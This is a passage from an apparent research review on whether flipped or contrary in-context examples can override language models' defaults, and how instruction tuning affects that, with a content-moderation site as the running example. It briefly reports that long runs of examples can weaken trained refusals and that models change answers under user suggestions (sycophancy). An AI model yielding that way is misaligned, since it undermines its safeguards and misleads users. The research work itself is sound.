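In the first formula, reversing the sign of every label exactly reverses the prediction, whatever the rank of U, so a small model would follow a full flip as completely as a large one. In the two-layer network, a full flip changes nothing at either size, because the units come in mirrored pairs that cancel the change of sign. Neither result matches what Wei and colleagues observed. The linear setting also has no default to overcome, since pretraining makes every rule exactly as likely as its opposite. It leaves out moral judgments, post-training and the meaning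 of label words, all of which may contribute to resistance in a real model.

The experiments by Shi and colleagues are more directly relevant than the theory. They flipped the labels on five classification tasks for Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using 16 examples and 1,000 test prompts per dataset. Accuracy fell further in the larger models, in both base and chat versions. This reproduces the overall trend from Wei and colleagues on openly available models, with many more test cases.

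They also added an irrelevant sentence to each film review and measured how strongly the final layer's attention linked the labels to each sentence. Llama 2 13B linked the labels mainly to the original review, while the 70-billion-parameter version linked them to both sentences. This fits the idea that larger models cover more features, although the comparison includes only two models.

Shi and colleagues present this sensitivity as a weakness, while Wei and colleagues present following flipped labels as an ability. It is an ability when the labels record the site's actual rule, but a weakness when they record a moderator's mistakes.

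### Where contrary examples take effect

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier parts of the prompt. Researchers can follow an answer as it forms by estimating what the model would answer if it stopped at each layer.

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave 11 models, the largest with 20 billion parameters, up to 40 examples whose labels were either correct or consistently swapped. Accuracy on the correct labels was similar in both conditions in the early layers, then diverged sharply at what the researchers call a critical layer. In GPT-J, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two of the datasets.

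Removing the layers after layer 16 raised GPT-J's accuracy with swapped examples from 37.4% to 47.7%, and lowered its accuracy with correct examples by only about 1.5 points. The conventional judgment was therefore partly available midway through the network, and the later layers moved the answer towards the labels in the prompt. The same change raised accuracy by less than one point in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, so the effect varies a good deal in size between models.

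A few attention heads accounted for much of the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect examples. Halawi and colleagues looked for late heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new text. Removing the five clearest cases from GPT-J narrowed the gap by 38.9% on average across 14 datasets, while removing five random heads did little. But on ETHOS, with half of the example labels wrong, removing the selected heads widened the gap by about 5%.

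The pattern did not depend on model size. GPT-J, which is much smaller than the largest models in Wei and colleagues' test, also copied the swapped labels rather than just becoming confused. On tasks with more than two labels, it picked the specific wrong label taught by the examples about twice as often after 40 examples as at the start. This is evidence against the simple claim that small models ignore contrary labels, which Kossen and colleagues also dispute.

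More recent work shows how the examples and the label's meaning could compete. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) traced how three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters learn labels from examples. At each label in the prompt, the model stores the label's identity together with the class of the text before it. When the model reads a new text, about ninety attention heads in the upper layers compare its class with the stored ones and copy the matching labels. About two dozen other heads, which the researchers call brakes, counteract the most recent label so that the model doesn't simply repeat it.

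When the labels are ordinary words for the categories, these heads produce the examples' influence on the answer, while the influence of the words' meanings comes from elsewhere in the network. Flipping the labels makes the two influences conflict. A model could therefore override its default either because it uses the examples more effectively or because the labels' meanings influence its answer less.

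In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) also found separate components for recognition and learning in models of up to 34 billion parameters. One set of attention heads moves the model's internal state towards the group of possible labels, and a largely different set moves it towards a particular label within that group. This ties Pan and colleagues' distinction to specific parts of the model, and shows how learning could improve with size while recognition stays flat.

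In one task from *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026), models had to infer an arithmetic operation from a few examples, one of which followed a different operation. The conflicting example lowered accuracy by an average of 16 points across four models with up to 8 billion parameters. Traces of both operations appeared in the early and middle layers, but the models settled on an answer only in the late layers. When the conflicting example turned a right answer from Qwen3-4B into a wrong one, the wrong answer followed that example's operation 81% of the time.

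A single mislabelled example in a moderation prompt could therefore do real damage. However, Jiao and colleagues chose tasks on which the models could only guess without examples, so the models had no default favouring either answer. A mislabelled post that agrees with the model's default might do more harm than one that contradicts it, but their experiment could not test this.

### Newer models

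Gao and Gao found that fairly small recent models can follow flipped labels, which Wei and colleagues had seen only in large models. They measured how strongly four open models from one family, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, favoured the flipped label over the ordinary one. The brake heads' influence on the meaning of the label words rose with this preference. The models may therefore follow flipped labels partly because they suppress the words' usual meaning, but four models from one family are not enough to establish this.

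Krishna Kumar gave eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters at most eight examples and found little flexibility. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, measured against the ordinary labels, on four of his eight tasks.

| Task | No examples | Eight correct examples | Eight flipped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 92.4% | 93.7% | 48.4% |
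| Hate speech (ETHOS) | 66.4% | 66.8% | 53.7% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |

On film reviews, the flipped examples neutralised the default but did not override it. The hate-speech result is harder to interpret because the model agreed with the ordinary labels on only two-thirds of cases to begin with, so even a complete reversal would have lowered agreement only to about 34%. On duplicate questions, flipped examples raised accuracy by 31 points, although every label in them was wrong. Presumably the examples showed the model what the task was and it then answered by its defaults, as Pan and colleagues' account of task recognition would predict.

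These results are hard to compare with those of Gao and Gao because the experiments used different tasks and scoring. Krishna Kumar's prompts also told the model to classify sentiment, which may have reinforced the usual meaning of the labels.

A search of the literature up to late 2026 found no flipped-label comparison of the most capable models from 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence is indirect and mixed.

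*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) reports a test of older models in which the prompt gave two examples, 7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7, followed by the problem 8 − 3. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro all answered 11, treating the minus sign as a plus, while GPT-3.5 answered 5. This fits the idea that stronger models adopt a contrary rule from fewer examples, but it is a single prompt about arithmetic. In some tests that instead redefine a familiar symbol in words, larger models have been more likely than smaller ones to keep its usual meaning.

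*AMEL* (2026) measures how far the positive or negative slant of an earlier conversation shifts a model's later judgments. Larger models' judgments usually shifted less. Among Anthropic's models, the standardised effect was 0.22 for Haiku 4.5, 0.18 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.17 for Opus 4.6. It was also 0.17 for GPT-5.2. Among Google's models, the larger one shifted more, with an effect of 0.27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.18 for Flash, although the result for Pro rests on fewer data. These findings are compatible with the flipped-label results, because the tone of earlier messages is not a rule and a good judge should disregard it. They suggest that larger models are not simply easier to influence.

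Many newer models also reason at length before answering, which the early flipped-label tests did not cover. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) reports that reasoning made models less sensitive to most kinds of influence on their moral choices but more susceptible to biased examples in the prompt. Those examples favoured one demographic group over another, so the experiment tested whether examples could sway a choice between people. It did not test whether a model could learn a new rule of conduct.

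## Does adding more examples remove the default?

Bayes' rule predicts that enough reliable contrary examples will override a default held with some doubt. In practice, more contrary examples usually weaken a model's default, and in several experiments they override it. Researchers disagree about whether any number of examples in the prompt can remove a default completely. Almost all the evidence comes from tasks in which models classify reviews, news stories and similar texts.

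### Filling the prompt with flipped labels

Kossen and colleagues ran the most thorough test. They used LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The nine tasks included classifying film reviews, financial news, hate speech and news topics, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

The researchers wanted to see the whole learning curve, from no examples to as many as would fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. A language model predicts each piece of its prompt from what comes before, so one pass over a prompt with 100 labelled reviews gives a prediction for the first label after no examples, for the second after one, and so on. The researchers repeated the flipped-label test with 100 random sets of examples.

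LLaMA and Falcon could process 2,048 tokens, or fragments of text, at a time, and LLaMA-2 could process 4,096. This left room for 13 to 140 examples, depending on the model and the length of the texts.

The larger models learned to predict flipped labels well above chance, but they remained less certain of their answers than they were with ordinary labels. Adding more examples to the prompt eventually stopped narrowing this gap. Kossen and colleagues concluded that examples cannot remove the effect of what a model learns about labels in pretraining.

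The table shows the results for LLaMA-2-70B, the most capable model tested, with as many examples as would fit in the prompt. Each gap is the result with ordinary labels minus the result with flipped ones, so a negative entropy gap means the model was less certain with flipped labels.

| Task | Number of labels | Examples | Accuracy gap (points) | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 2 | 140 | 2 | −0.17 |
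| Hate speech | 2 | 76 | 0 | −0.26 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | 2 | 28 | 7 | −0.26 |
| Financial news | 3 | 73 | 13 | −0.40 |
| News topics (AG News) | 4 | 45 | 51 | −1.00 |

On film reviews, flipping the labels lowered the model's accuracy by only two points. The entropy gap was also fairly small. Assuming natural logarithms, a model that gave its answers a probability of 99% with ordinary labels would give them about 94% with flipped ones. Someone who only uses the model's top answer would hardly notice the difference. Accuracy on the same task fell more for smaller models, by 14 points for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and 34 points for the 7-billion version.

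On hate speech, the model followed the flipped labels as accurately as the ordinary ones, within a sampling error of about six points. But its entropy rose by 0.26, close to the rise of 0.31 that Kossen and colleagues found when they assigned the labels at random. The model was therefore only slightly more confident in its answers than if the labels had followed no pattern.

News topics were much harder. With four labels there is no single opposite, so the researchers rotated them. World news became "sports", sports became "business", business became "science and technology", and science and technology became "world". The model had to learn four separate reassignments, whereas with two labels it only had to reverse its usual answer. It also saw only about 11 examples per label, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it had only about 14 per label on the RTE task and lost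 just 7 points there.

These results are weak evidence that the effect is permanent. Kossen and colleagues argue from the plateau that more examples probably would not close the gap, but they could not test this because a model's performance deteriorates when the prompt exceeds its context window. They also tested no models trained with human feedback, so their results don't cover the kind of post-training that many chatbots receive.

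### How much of the gap comes from the default?

Kossen and colleagues tested whether models do badly with flipped labels because they are slow to learn any new labelling. They replaced "positive" and "negative" with the letters A and B. The models learned these arbitrary labels more slowly than the ordinary ones but faster than the flipped ones. It made little difference which letter stood for favourable reviews, as we would expect if the models had no prior preference between the two.

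The researchers also built a task that no model could have seen in training. They took 109 private messages between two of them and asked the models to identify who wrote each one, with the writers' first names as labels. Nearly all the models did better than chance, and swapping the names barely changed the accuracy of the LLaMA-2 models. So a swap has little effect when pretraining has not led a model to favour one labelling, which supports the idea that the default causes much of the gap on familiar tasks.

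Another test included the review that the model had to classify among ten examples. One copy with a flipped label improved the model's accuracy, though not to 100%. With four copies, accuracy reached 100% whether the labels were ordinary, arbitrary or flipped. A model can therefore write "negative" after a glowing review if the examples repeat that exact pairing often enough, but it is less reliable at applying flipped labels to reviews that aren't among the examples.

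This matters for the site that removes thank-you notes, because many of them are nearly identical. A model that removes every "Thanks!" after four examples labeled for removal may only be repeating the label. To test whether it has learned more, the operator should use thank-you notes with new wording, along with the insult and the polite but useful post described earlier.

### The order of the examples and instructions about the flip

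Kossen and colleagues also tested prompts that switched from ordinary to flipped labels, switched from flipped to ordinary, or alternated between the two. Once a prompt had included equal numbers of both, the model's predictions usually favoured the more recent labelling. The order of the examples would make no difference in the odds formula.

This preference for recent examples might help explain why performance levels off, though the researchers did not test this. If a model relies mainly on the last part of the prompt, adding more examples before it will have little effect. Their result also suggests that an operator who has changed a rule should leave decisions made under the old rule out of the prompt, or at least not put them last.

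The researchers also told the models about the flip before giving any examples. One instruction explained that negative means positive and positive means negative. Others told the model to ignore all prior knowledge or to flip the meaning of every answer. The instructions worked best on film reviews with LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B, but even there they helped only when the prompt contained few examples, and performance sometimes dipped as examples were added. The instructions had surprisingly little effect on LLaMA-2-70B.

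The dip may mean that the instruction influenced the models less as the prompt grew. Kossen and colleagues thought a more capable model might be able to reverse all its answers from the instruction alone. They were less sure that such a model would then learn as well from flipped examples as from ordinary ones.

### What eight examples can show

Krishna Kumar used much shorter prompts, with up to eight flipped examples, but drew the stronger conclusion that models with 1 to 12 billion parameters cannot learn to reverse the meaning of a label. His main evidence is that the models' "semantic override rate" was zero in every test, but that measure is zero by definition, even for a model that reverses its labels perfectly.

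With eight examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct matched the flipped label (a measure called prompt alignment) on 52.6% of film reviews and 46.3% of the hate-speech cases in ETHOS. The examples therefore cancelled out the model's default but did not get it to follow the flipped rule consistently.

In some of his other results, the flipped examples do override the default. The next table gives accuracy on film reviews, measured against the ordinary labels, so lower scores mean the model followed the flipped examples more often.

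| Model | No examples | 1 flipped | 2 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 90.5% | 78.5% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 37.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.4% | 86.6% | 76.4% | 68.6% | 47.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84.2% | 87.3% | 87.0% | 80.7% | 60.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 89.6% | 90.1% | 85.0% | 73.0% | 63.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 94.1% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 81.6% |

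With eight examples, the base Llama model followed the flipped labels on 62.6% of reviews, which contradicts the claim that models of this size cannot follow flipped labels, but Gemma-3-4B barely changed. In the other four models, accuracy was still falling steeply between four and eight examples. The experiment stopped at eight, so it is unknown where their accuracy would level off.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the log odds of an answer that matched the flip rose from −2.2 with no examples to 0.1 with eight. If they kept rising at the same rate, a rough estimate is that the model would follow the flip on about 92% of reviews after 16 examples. The plateau that Kossen and colleagues found is a good reason to expect a slower rise, but these data show no fixed limit.

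A model can score below 50% with flipped examples without overriding a default. On ETHOS, the base Llama model scored 34.6% with eight flipped examples, but it had scored only 40.5% with no examples, so it had no conventional default to overturn. Eight correct examples raised its accuracy to 75.2%, so the labels clearly affected its answers. For a task like this, comparing the scores with correct and flipped examples is more informative than comparing either score with chance.

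### Longer prompts

Krishna Kumar's eight examples only neutralised the default of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Bigelow and colleagues gave the same model up to 128 examples. Their flipped-label test on financial news rotated three labels, much as the news-topic task above rotated four, and they report that the model learned to use the rotated labels.

In the persona tests, the learning curves were S-shaped. The model's answers changed slowly at first, then rapidly around the point where both answers were equally likely, and then levelled off. Researchers who run a short experiment can therefore mistake the slow start of the curve for a limit. Model size also affected how soon the rapid change came. Llama-3.1-70B began to match a persona after only a few examples, while smaller models often needed more.

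Even very small models respond to flipped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* tested seven models with roughly 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, using up to 32 examples. All seven scored higher against the flipped labels than they had with no examples, and the gains grew as the prompt got longer. But the gains don't show that the models overrode their defaults. A model that agrees with the ordinary labels 80% of the time starts at 20% against the flipped ones, so a gain of 30 points would only bring it to chance.

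Research on even longer prompts has mostly used ordinary labels. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) found that accuracy kept improving with thousands of examples on many tasks with a large number of possible labels. The order of the examples also mattered less in long prompts than in short ones. The gains did not come from processing many examples together, which suggests that a longer prompt helps mainly because it is more likely to contain an example that resembles the new case.

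In *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024) found that leading models did well with up to 64,000 tokens when a task only required finding a few similar examples. Many models became much worse at only 16,000 tokens when the task required understanding all the examples.

The site's rule could involve both abilities. To remove another thank-you note, a model may only need to find similar notes in the prompt. To work out that posts must add information, it has to compare the thank-you notes with the curt corrections, the insults and the polite posts that also contain an answer. A longer list of past decisions may therefore help the model more with familiar kinds of post than with working out the rule. Neither group of researchers tested a rule like this.

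Extra examples can also do harm if they lack variety. In *In-Context Fixation (2026)*, the accuracy of six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters fell to 12% or less when every example had the same label. When the labels were five nonsense words, the models gave those words 42% to 67% of the probability. So labels can strongly affect which words a small model uses, even when they teach it no rule. If the operator's prompt contained fifty thank-you notes, all labelled "violation", the model might start to call everything a violation. Bertsch and colleagues also found that models perform worse when examples with the same label are grouped together, so it makes sense to mix removed and allowed posts throughout the prompt.

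Arora and colleagues found that long runs of examples can also weaken trained refusals. A longer prompt may therefore affect more of a model's behaviour than the operator intends.

### When examples fail and fine-tuning works

Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, compared learning from examples in the prompt with fine-tuning, which uses the examples to change the model's weights. They also combined the two methods by fine-tuning the model on prompts that contained several labelled examples, then testing it on prompts that also contained examples.

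One of their tasks, Navigate, gives the model a list of movements, such as steps and turns, and asks whether they lead back to the starting point. In the flipped version, the correct answer is "no" when the route returns to the start and "yes" when it doesn't. The researchers had up to 150 examples for training and kept another 100 for testing.

Gemma-2 27B did very poorly on the flipped version of the navigation task when it could only learn from examples in the prompt. Both forms of fine-tuning worked much better, especially the one that also put examples in the prompt. With fewer than ten examples, ordinary fine-tuning seemed to have an advantage because its answers were close to random. With the methods that put examples in the prompt, the model was already solving the navigation problem but giving the usual answer, which counted as wrong, so it could score worse than guessing.

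The researchers also told the model, in both the fine-tuning data and the test prompts, that all the answers were flipped. This instruction substantially improved the results of both forms of fine-tuning. In Kossen and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, instructions stopped helping as the number of examples grew. The results may differ because fine-tuning gave the model practice in applying the instruction, but the experiments also used different models and tasks.

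Navigate may be harder to flip than film reviews because the model has to work out the correct answer before reversing it. With reviews, it can associate favourable language directly with the word "negative". On Navigate, two routes that look alike can have different answers, so copying the label of a similar example won't work. Bornschein and colleagues scored the most probable label, so the model couldn't write out its reasoning first. The thank-you rule might be difficult for the same reason, since the model has to decide whether a post adds information before applying a label that may go against its usual judgment.

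Learning from examples can fail even when there is no default to overcome. Bornschein and colleagues also used a parity task that Agarwal, Singh and colleagues proposed in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024). The model sees a string of 20 zeros and ones and has to write, for each digit, whether the number of ones so far is "even" or "odd". With 100 examples in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro got about 20% of the strings completely right. Gemma-2 27B barely reached 2% with 300 examples. After fine-tuning on about 100 examples, Gemma got every string right, and the combined method needed only about 30.

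Performance can also level off with ordinary labels. Without any fine-tuning, Gemma-2 27B averaged 64.6% across 23 difficult reasoning tasks with 30 examples to draw on and 64.2% with about 150. So a plateau alone does not show that a default is limiting the model. Kossen and colleagues have stronger evidence because they compared flipped and ordinary labels with the same number of examples, and the difference remained.

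### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Measured by accuracy, LLaMA-2-70B overrode its default on hate speech, but the default still strongly affected its confidence. Whether that counts as failure depends on how the operator uses the model. A site that acts on the top answer needs only that answer to be right, but a site that automatically removes posts only above a confidence threshold, such as 95%, might leave most of the thank-you notes in place.

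Prompt length and the choice of model explain much of the rest. Eight examples neutralised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's default on film reviews, while a longer prompt got it to use rotated labels for financial news, which should be a harder task. The base GPT-3 models that Wei and colleagues tested fell only to chance with 32 flipped examples, but many of them barely beat chance with correct labels, so these results provide little evidence that a strong default survives a long prompt.

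The case for a permanent default is weakest for two-label tasks, where a capable model given dozens of examples can follow flipped labels almost as accurately as ordinary ones. It is stronger for tasks like Navigate and the four rotated news topics, although the difficulty of the new rule may explain part of the resistance there. None of these experiments gave a recent model hundreds of examples of a moral rule that contradicts convention, so they don't show whether examples can override a judgment about conduct as easily as the usual meaning of "positive".

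## What do instruction tuning and other post-training add to the resistance?

The best-known evidence that post-training makes defaults harder to overturn comes from comparing Google's PaLM models with their instruction-tuned versions, Flan-PaLM. In the flipped-label test described earlier, Wei and colleagues found that PaLM's accuracy, measured against the ordinary labels, fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM's never fell below chance at any model size.

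Flan-PaLM was nevertheless better than PaLM at learning from examples when the labels were meaningless words, "foo" and "bar". The 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat the PaLM model of the same size by 9.6 points and nearly matched the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. Its trouble with flipped labels therefore doesn't come from a general inability to learn from examples.

The training data may explain why both the ability to learn from examples and the use of label meanings changed. This kind of instruction tuning uses ordinary tasks phrased as instructions, with labelled examples in some of the prompts and ordinary words as the correct answers. The examples always agree with the meanings of the label words, so a model can improve by relying on either. Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning strengthened both abilities, but the use of label meanings more. They could not tell whether the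 tuned models relied more on associations they already had or had acquired new ones.

### Instruction-tuned models that do follow flipped labels

One result from the same experiments seems to contradict this. The InstructGPT model text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned, yet its accuracy fell to 22.5% when every label was flipped, lower than any PaLM model's. Instruction tuning evidently doesn't always prevent a model from overriding its defaults.

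Wei and colleagues did not measure the effect of tuning by comparing the InstructGPT models with GPT-3, because they did not know whether the two families started from the same base models. Text-davinci-002 may have started from a more flexible base model and lost some of that flexibility in tuning, or OpenAI's tuning may have had a different effect from Google's. Comparing PaLM with Flan-PaLM isolates the effect of tuning better, but it covers only one company's methods from 2022.

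A newer pair of models gives a different picture. Gao and Gao compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B on prompts with twelve labelled sentences. The labels were the natural words for the categories, such as "animal" and "food", and each prompt appeared once with these labels in their usual places and once with them swapped. The researchers measured the model's margin, which is the log probability of the label that fits the examples minus that of the other label. They then split it into two parts:

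margin with ordinary labels = R + P

margin with flipped labels = R − P

R is the pull of the examples and P is the pull of the words' meanings.

The pull of the examples, R, rose from 2.87 in the base model to 7.30 in the tuned model, and the pull of the words, P, rose from 2.52 to 6.75. Gao and Gao had predicted that only the pull of the words would grow. Because both grew to about two and a half times their earlier size, the balance between them barely changed. With flipped labels, the average margin slightly favoured the examples in both versions, by 0.35 before tuning and 0.55 after.

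In the formula from Bigelow and colleagues, the number of examples needed to bring the default's probability below one half depends on the ratio of the prior to the weight of the evidence. If post-training multiplies both by the same factor, that number stays the same, but the model becomes more confident in the default before reaching it and in the contrary rule after passing it.

Gao and Gao also traced the change inside the model. The attention heads that copy labels from the examples in the base model still did most of the copying after tuning. Removing another group of heads in the upper half of the network raised the pull of the words' meanings by 4.9, compared with about 2 in the base model. Tuning therefore seems to have strengthened both this pull and the heads that limit it. The comparison covers one small model and categories with no moral content, but it shows that Flan-PaLM's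 pattern is not universal.

### Training on meaningless labels

If instruction tuning teaches models to trust label words, training on meaningless labels might undo the effect. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) tested this on Flan-PaLM in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*. Jerry Wei also led the flipped-label experiments.

For symbol tuning, the researchers built prompts from 22 classification datasets, with two to ten examples per category. They removed the instructions and replaced the usual labels with random symbols from a set of about 30,000 numbers, words and character strings. A film review might be labeled "foo" in one prompt and given an unrelated number in the next, so the model could answer correctly only by working out from the examples which symbol went with which category. The training was fairly light, at 4,000 steps for the two smaller models and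 1,000 for the largest.

They then tested the models on eleven datasets used in neither symbol tuning nor the original instruction tuning. For the flipped-label test, they kept only the two-label tasks and counted the flipped label as correct, so here a score above 50% means the model has overridden its default.

Before symbol tuning, the Flan-PaLM models scored far below 50% with flipped labels, even on tasks that were not among the roughly 1,800 used in instruction tuning. Their resistance was therefore not limited to tasks whose ordinary labels they had been trained on.

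Symbol tuning greatly improved accuracy on flipped labels, although the training included no examples of them. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on three kinds of prompt.

| Flan-PaLM model | Flipped labels | Arbitrary labels, with instructions | Ordinary labels, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | +26.5 | +15.8 | −6.3 |
| 62 billion parameters | +33.7 | +14.4 | +1.2 |
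| 540 billion parameters | +34.0 | +9.3 | +2.2 |

Even after these gains, average performance on flipped labels was not significantly better than guessing. Symbol tuning therefore usually neutralised the default without overriding it. On a few datasets the models did clearly follow the flipped labels, whereas the instruction-tuned versions had not done so on any. The symbol-tuned models matched or slightly beat the original PaLM models, so symbol tuning roughly restored the flexibility that instruction tuning had removed.

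In the smallest model, this gain came with lower accuracy on ordinary labels. Wei, Hou and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted and lost some of its prior knowledge. The larger models improved on all three kinds of prompt, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

Symbol tuning also helped with tasks that did not involve labels. When models had to infer an operation on a list of numbers, such as removing the last element, accuracy rose by 18.2 points for the smallest model and 3.6 for the largest. The training therefore seems to have improved learning from examples more generally, as well as reducing the influence of particular words.

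It's less clear how much symbol tuning would help the operator of the question-and-answer site. It might make a model more likely to use "violation" in an unusual way, but the model could still group posts by courtesy. None of these experiments tested a rule that required a new grouping of socially acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

### Adapting to one person's answers

Flipping a label is an artificial task. Sorensen and colleagues tested whether a model can pick up a person's views or tastes from a few of their past answers, which is closer to ordinary use. This tests in-context steerability rather than a skill the model already has. Their task collection, Spectrum Suite, includes opinion surveys, different people's ratings of hateful comments, chatbot preferences and draws from random distributions.

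The researchers compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. To make the comparison fair, they tried each tuned model with the base model's prompt and two chat-style prompts, then used whichever prompt worked best.

In 76 comparisons, each covering one model family on one task, the tuned version was significantly less accurate than the untuned version in 35, about as accurate in 33, and more accurate in 7 (the published counts add up to 75). Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot response a person would prefer, which is close to what developers train chat models to do.

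In the same comparison on eight tests of general ability, including reading comprehension, common sense and the sentiment of film reviews, tuning rarely lowered accuracy. Out of 24 comparisons, accuracy rose in 8, stayed about the same in 13 and fell in 2. The tuned models could still use examples when a question had one correct answer, but they were worse at using them to work out which answer a particular person would give.

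This result is broader than the Flan-PaLM one, since it covers models from three developers and dozens of tasks. But it measures resistance less directly, because a person's answers may agree with the model's default, and a model can fail to predict them for many reasons. Sorensen and colleagues propose that instruction tuning creates very strong priors, but they also suggest that developers may optimise too heavily for questions with a single answer or for particular benchmarks. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

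### How much of the damage is overconfidence?

One task used the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's values. The prompt gave the model up to 21 of a respondent's earlier answers, and the model predicted the next one. The table compares the base and tuned versions with a third version that Sorensen and colleagues trained.

| Model | Version | Loss | Accuracy | Calibration error |
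|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Base | 1.50 | 42.1% | 0.015 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 4.10 | 40.4% | 0.223 |
| | Spectrum-tuned | 1.36 | 42.6% | 0.006 |
| Qwen3-14B | Base | 1.74 | 41.1% | 0.020 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 4.35 | 40.6% | 0.191 |
| | Spectrum-tuned | 1.48 | 44.3% | 0.017 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 1.57 | 41.6% | 0.012 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 1.76 | 39.4% | 0.024 |
| | Spectrum-tuned | 1.42 | 41.7% | 0.005 |

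Loss is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer, averaged over many questions. It is especially high when a model is confident and wrong. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so 0.223 means the two differ by about 22 percentage points.

Instruction tuning lowered Gemma's accuracy by less than two points but raised its loss from 1.50 to 4.10, which means the typical probability it assigned to the right answer fell from 22% to less than 2%. Qwen changed in much the same way. Llama lost about as much accuracy as Gemma, but its loss and calibration hardly worsened, so the overconfidence depends on how a developer trains a model.

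Much of the damage to Gemma and Qwen was severe overconfidence. Their top answers were nearly as good as before, so the change matters mainly to operators who rely on the model's confidence, for instance to send uncertain cases to a human moderator.

Overconfidence can also make a model look more resistant than it is. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measures how often models abandon their own answer when a user suggests another one. Post-training made the lead of a model's preferred answer roughly two to twenty times as large, while accuracy on most of the tests changed by only a few points. Post-trained models changed their answers less often than base models did. But among answers held with equal certainty, the suggestions pushed post-trained models at least as much as base models.

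In terms of Bayes' rule, those models had a stronger prior but gave new evidence about as much weight as before, so it would take more evidence to change their answers. In Gao and Gao's experiment, the weight of the examples grew along with the prior, so the number of examples needed would stay about the same. Both results may be right, because a user's suggestion differs from a set of labelled examples.

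### Training for steerability

The third version of each model in the table above was trained with a method called Spectrum Tuning. Sorensen and colleagues trained the base models on data for more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, holding back some of the sources for testing. A training sequence normally begins with a description of a task, such as predicting one person's survey answers, followed by many examples in random order. The researchers left the description out of one sequence in five. The model predicts each answer in turn, and the training adjusts it only for errors in the answers.

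The description comes first in the sequence, so the model has to predict the first example from the description alone, and it does best by spreading its probability over all the plausible answers. With each further example, it can narrow that range to fit the particular person or process. The training therefore rewards starting with a broad prior and updating it at the right speed as evidence comes in.

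On tasks from sources held back for testing, Spectrum Tuning achieved a lower loss than the base model in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy was tied in ten comparisons, rose in three and fell in two. The method thus mostly preserved how accurately the base models adapted to examples, and made their confidence more realistic.

Applying Spectrum Tuning to instruction-tuned models, instead of the usual base models, cut their average loss on multiple-choice tasks from 2.62 times that of the standard Spectrum-tuned models to 1.08 times. Most of the damage from instruction tuning was therefore reversible, so the models had not lost what they needed to adapt.

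In the other test, the researchers used the same format but trained on questions with single correct answers. On the measures of steerability, this did about as well as training on an equal amount of data on opinions and preferences. For steerability, learning from a long run of related examples may matter more than what the examples are about. Data on opinions had a clearer advantage when the model had to reproduce the spread of answers in a population.

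Gemma followed precise instructions less well after Spectrum tuning than after ordinary instruction tuning, scoring 0.41 against 0.81 on the IFEval test. Spectrum-tuned models also try to follow whatever the description and examples call for, regardless of content, so Sorensen and colleagues say that a developer who wanted to restrict harmful uses would have to modify the method. They tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters.

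### When a model favours one side of a disagreement

Comparisons of released models can't show which part of post-training causes the resistance, because developers change many things at once. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) ran a more controlled experiment. They trained models to take one side in disagreements about values, then tested how well the models could still take the other side on request.

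Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. The questions fall into six cultural dimensions, such as individual choice against duty to a group, or deference to authority against equal voice. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, and trained a separate copy of each model towards each side of each dimension, for twelve runs per model. They held back all questions about work and family for testing.

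A model counted as steerable on a question only if it could take either side when prompted. Separate prompts described each side as a principle and told the model to follow it even if it would otherwise recommend something else.

Before this training, Llama-3.1 passed this test on 88% of questions. It passed on 27% after 48 training updates and on 0.9% by the end of training. By then it chose the trained side on almost every question when the prompt stated no principle. The results for work and family were almost the same as for the other topics, so the model had learned a general preference rather than answers to particular questions.

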